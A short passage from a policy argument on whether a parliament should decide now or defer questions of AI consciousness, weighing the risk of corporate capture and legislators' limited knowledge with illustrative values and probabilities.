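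Companies may have almost as much influence over today's legislators as over future ones, and today's legislators know less about AI consciousness. Expecting capture later therefore doesn't necessarily justify having Parliament decide now. If these problems reduced the value of deciding now to 30, deferral with the minimum protections would be the better choice, even with only a 10% chance of a good decision later.
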